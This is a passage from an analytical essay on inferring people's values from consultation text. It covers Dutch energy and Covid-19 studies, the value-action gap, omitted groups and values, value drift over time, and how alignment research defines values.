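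Haidt's clearest cases are taboos, while Morris and colleagues studied choosing a home, which involves little moral emotion and nobody to persuade. Dividing points between energy policies is somewhere in between. Haidt also presents his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. The residents wrote whatever came to mind, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about all nine attributes. Their results support asking people how much each value mattered, but not assuming that a value mattered less because someone left it out of a sentence.

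Liscio and colleagues partly avoid the dispute by saying they don't try to model how individuals make moral decisions. They focus on deliberation because it can support and legitimise public participation. On this view, a motivation counts because a citizen offers it to the government as a reason, whatever caused the choice. That makes sense for a consultation, but the result is a ranking of the reasons people are willing to give in public. Such a ranking isn't enough for a personal assistant that has to choose something its user will be happy with.

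Choices are also imperfect evidence of values, because people often don't act on values they sincerely hold. Researchers call this the value-action gap. A tenant may care about sustainability but have no solar panels because the landlord won't allow them. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because a manager asks them to. They argue that people make such compromises in the short term but tend to return to their values over time. The corrections in the energy study always follow the written reason over the choice, so they would hide a real conflict between a person's values and choices.

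### What people write and what they do

One way to compare measures of values is to see which is more closely related to behaviour. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) had 767 online workers write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also rated 57 items in Schwartz's values questionnaire. A program then grouped words that tended to occur together, which produced 16 themes from the essays about values, such as honesty and family, and 27 from the essays about behaviour, such as chores and travel.

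The themes from people's own words were linked to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the questionnaire scores were linked to 6. Boyd and colleagues conclude that free text is a better guide to behaviour than questionnaires. They also report that the essays about behaviour closely matched people's answers to a separate questionnaire about what they had done recently.

The links were weak, however. The researchers counted any correlation of about 0.1 or more, so a value theme might explain only 1% of the variation in a behaviour. Chance doesn't explain why the text produced 14 links and the questionnaire only six. The text had more opportunities to produce a link, with 16 themes against the questionnaire's ten values, but with 767 people, chance alone should account for only about two of the text's links and one or two of the questionnaire's.

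Shared vocabulary is a more serious problem. "Child" was a typical word both in the value theme about family and in the behaviour theme about family care, and "friend" also appeared on both sides. A parent who mentioned a child in both essays would strengthen the link between the two themes in a way that questionnaire answers could not. Boyd and colleagues removed such overlaps in a second study, of 130,828 Facebook users who had each written at least 200 words, and again found far more links with the text than with the questionnaire. But they now measured both values and behaviours by counting words in the same posts, and some of the "behaviours" were topics such as severe weather. Neither study tested whether values predicted what people did later.

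Later studies have often judged estimates from text by comparing them with questionnaires, as in the study with the chatbot Day. If questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour, a close match with one is limited evidence of validity. *Knowing But Not Doing* gives some reason for this concern, since it found limited agreement between people's questionnaire answers and their decisions. The results for homes and films suggest that self-reports work much better when people describe choices they have just made, using concrete attributes. That fits the case for context-specific values, although none of these studies compared general and specific values directly. A municipality could do so by estimating residents' rankings with a general and a context-specific list of values in one consultation, then checking which rankings better predicted how the same residents divided their points in the next.

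### People and values that drop out

An estimate can be right for everyone it covers and still misrepresent the public. Of the 1,376 participants in the energy consultation, 500 wrote no motivation. If the municipality leaves them out, the estimate covers only people willing to explain themselves. Including them means relying on their points, and a ranking based on those always puts cost-effectiveness first or joint first. More than a third of participants would then count in favour of cost-effectiveness whatever they wanted, and recruiting more people wouldn't remove this bias.

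Rare values disappear in a similar way. The energy study kept only the five most common of its 18 values, and knowledge wasn't among them. If a resident gives all 100 points to the municipality because it has the necessary expertise, the points produce a five-way tie, and the reason matches none of the five values. The system would estimate that this resident has no priorities, even though the resident clearly prioritized knowledge.

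Liscio and colleagues chose the five values to demonstrate their methods, not to describe the residents, and they say that a real application must handle longer lists that change during the process. A longer list would help this resident, but a model would have few examples of some values to learn from. Frequency is also a poor measure of importance, because a concern that only 20 people share may be the most important one to each of them.

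The format also leaves out some reasons, because residents could explain only the options they gave points to. Someone who gave no points to the market option because companies might ignore the villages had no obvious place to say so. The Covid-19 consultation did ask participants which options the government should reject, and why.

The corpus may leave out some people affected by a decision. The Covid-19 lists came from residents, who could recommend measures that raised the pressure on health care by up to 50%. Health-care workers would have had to cope with that pressure, and they might have ranked safe staffing, or not having to choose between patients, high on their own list. The program that selects opinions for annotators favours unusual ones, but it can't select an opinion that nobody submitted. A separate consultation with health-care workers would show whether the residents' lists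 were missing anything.

### Lists that age

Liscio and colleagues see stability as an advantage of values. Learning how citizens weigh sustainability against cost when they discuss solar panel subsidies should help a policymaker with similar decisions later. Tzeng and Dignum, however, argue that values shift with culture and experience, that values and behaviour shape each other, and that a concrete value that works today can become outdated.

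Both can be right, because they are partly about different things. Someone's general concern for security may last for decades, while the specific values that express it depend on events. Context-specific values are more useful than general ones for a particular decision, but they will probably need replacing sooner.

The Dutch lists show how quickly this could happen. Citizens wrote the Covid-19 opinions in about a week in spring 2020, before there was a vaccine. A year later, a value such as autonomy would still have mattered in arguments about vaccination certificates. But no one had written about being turned away from a café for lack of a certificate, so a classifier trained on these opinions might have missed the connection.

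What people mean by a value's name can also change. In April 2020, a resident who wanted energy independence might have pictured a village with its own solar panels. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the same words might have suggested doing without Russian gas. A system that kept the old keywords could find the value in new opinions but misrepresent what people meant.

A resident's estimated ranking may differ between two consultations because their priorities changed or because the system misread a sentence in one of them, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers could measure the error by consulting the same residents again after two weeks, when few people's values will have changed. Differences after two years would then be good evidence of change only if they were larger than the two-week differences.

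### How alignment research treats values

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, often ignores these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. It classified 53% as treating values as static.

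Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Two of the reviewers read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values (kappa 0.221), but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static (kappa 0.133). A paper could also count as treating values as static just because it didn't explain how they change. Smart and colleagues describe their overall agreement as around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%. They didn't resolve every disagreement, and they don't present the scoring as objective. People who label opinions with values have much the same difficulties as these reviewers.

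The sample used by Smart and colleagues also influences their results. They started from four well-known papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, and selected heavily cited papers that cite those four. In such training, people or models usually choose the better of two answers, so it isn't surprising that most of the selected papers rely on preferences. The first and third criticisms largely don't apply to the Delft studies, which define values and identify the people who hold them. The criticism about change is more relevant, because the Delft studies drew their lists and estimates from consultations that each ran only once.

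### From what people value to what a system should do

Even a valid, current ranking from everyone affected only describes what people value. Liscio and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, which studies the principles that guide people, and distinguish it from theories of how people ought to act. Concluding that a municipality should build fewer turbines because most residents put the landscape first requires a further premise, such as that a municipality should follow its residents' priorities.

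The case for this premise is strong. The residents have to live with the result, and the municipality is accountable to them. A system that doesn't use their values will use someone else's, probably those of the officials or developers who set its goals, and residents may find these harder to see and dispute. If a decision affects only one person, such as how to order the posts in their feed, few people would object to using that person's values.

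The case against it is that people's priorities can be misinformed or unfair. Haidt cites work by Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often cause poor or even disastrous results in public policy and public health. And if 80% of residents want to protect the landscape around their homes by putting every turbine next to one village, the villagers could accept that the estimates are accurate and still object that the plan is unfair. Data about residents can't determine how much protection a minority should get. Tzeng and Dignum similarly argue that combining different people's values is a normative problem and not merely one of optimisation.

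A defender of using people's values could reply that residents also care about fairness, and that many would reject the plan if they thought about the village. The residents' own values, after reflection, would then limit the majority. But the system would have to estimate what residents would think after hearing from the villagers, and a sentence in a consultation shows only what someone thought that day. The municipality could show residents the plan and its effects on the village, then let them revise their advice. If most of them still wanted the plan, the municipality would have to decide whether a majority may impose such a burden on a minority, and a more accurate estimate of everyone's values wouldn't answer that question.
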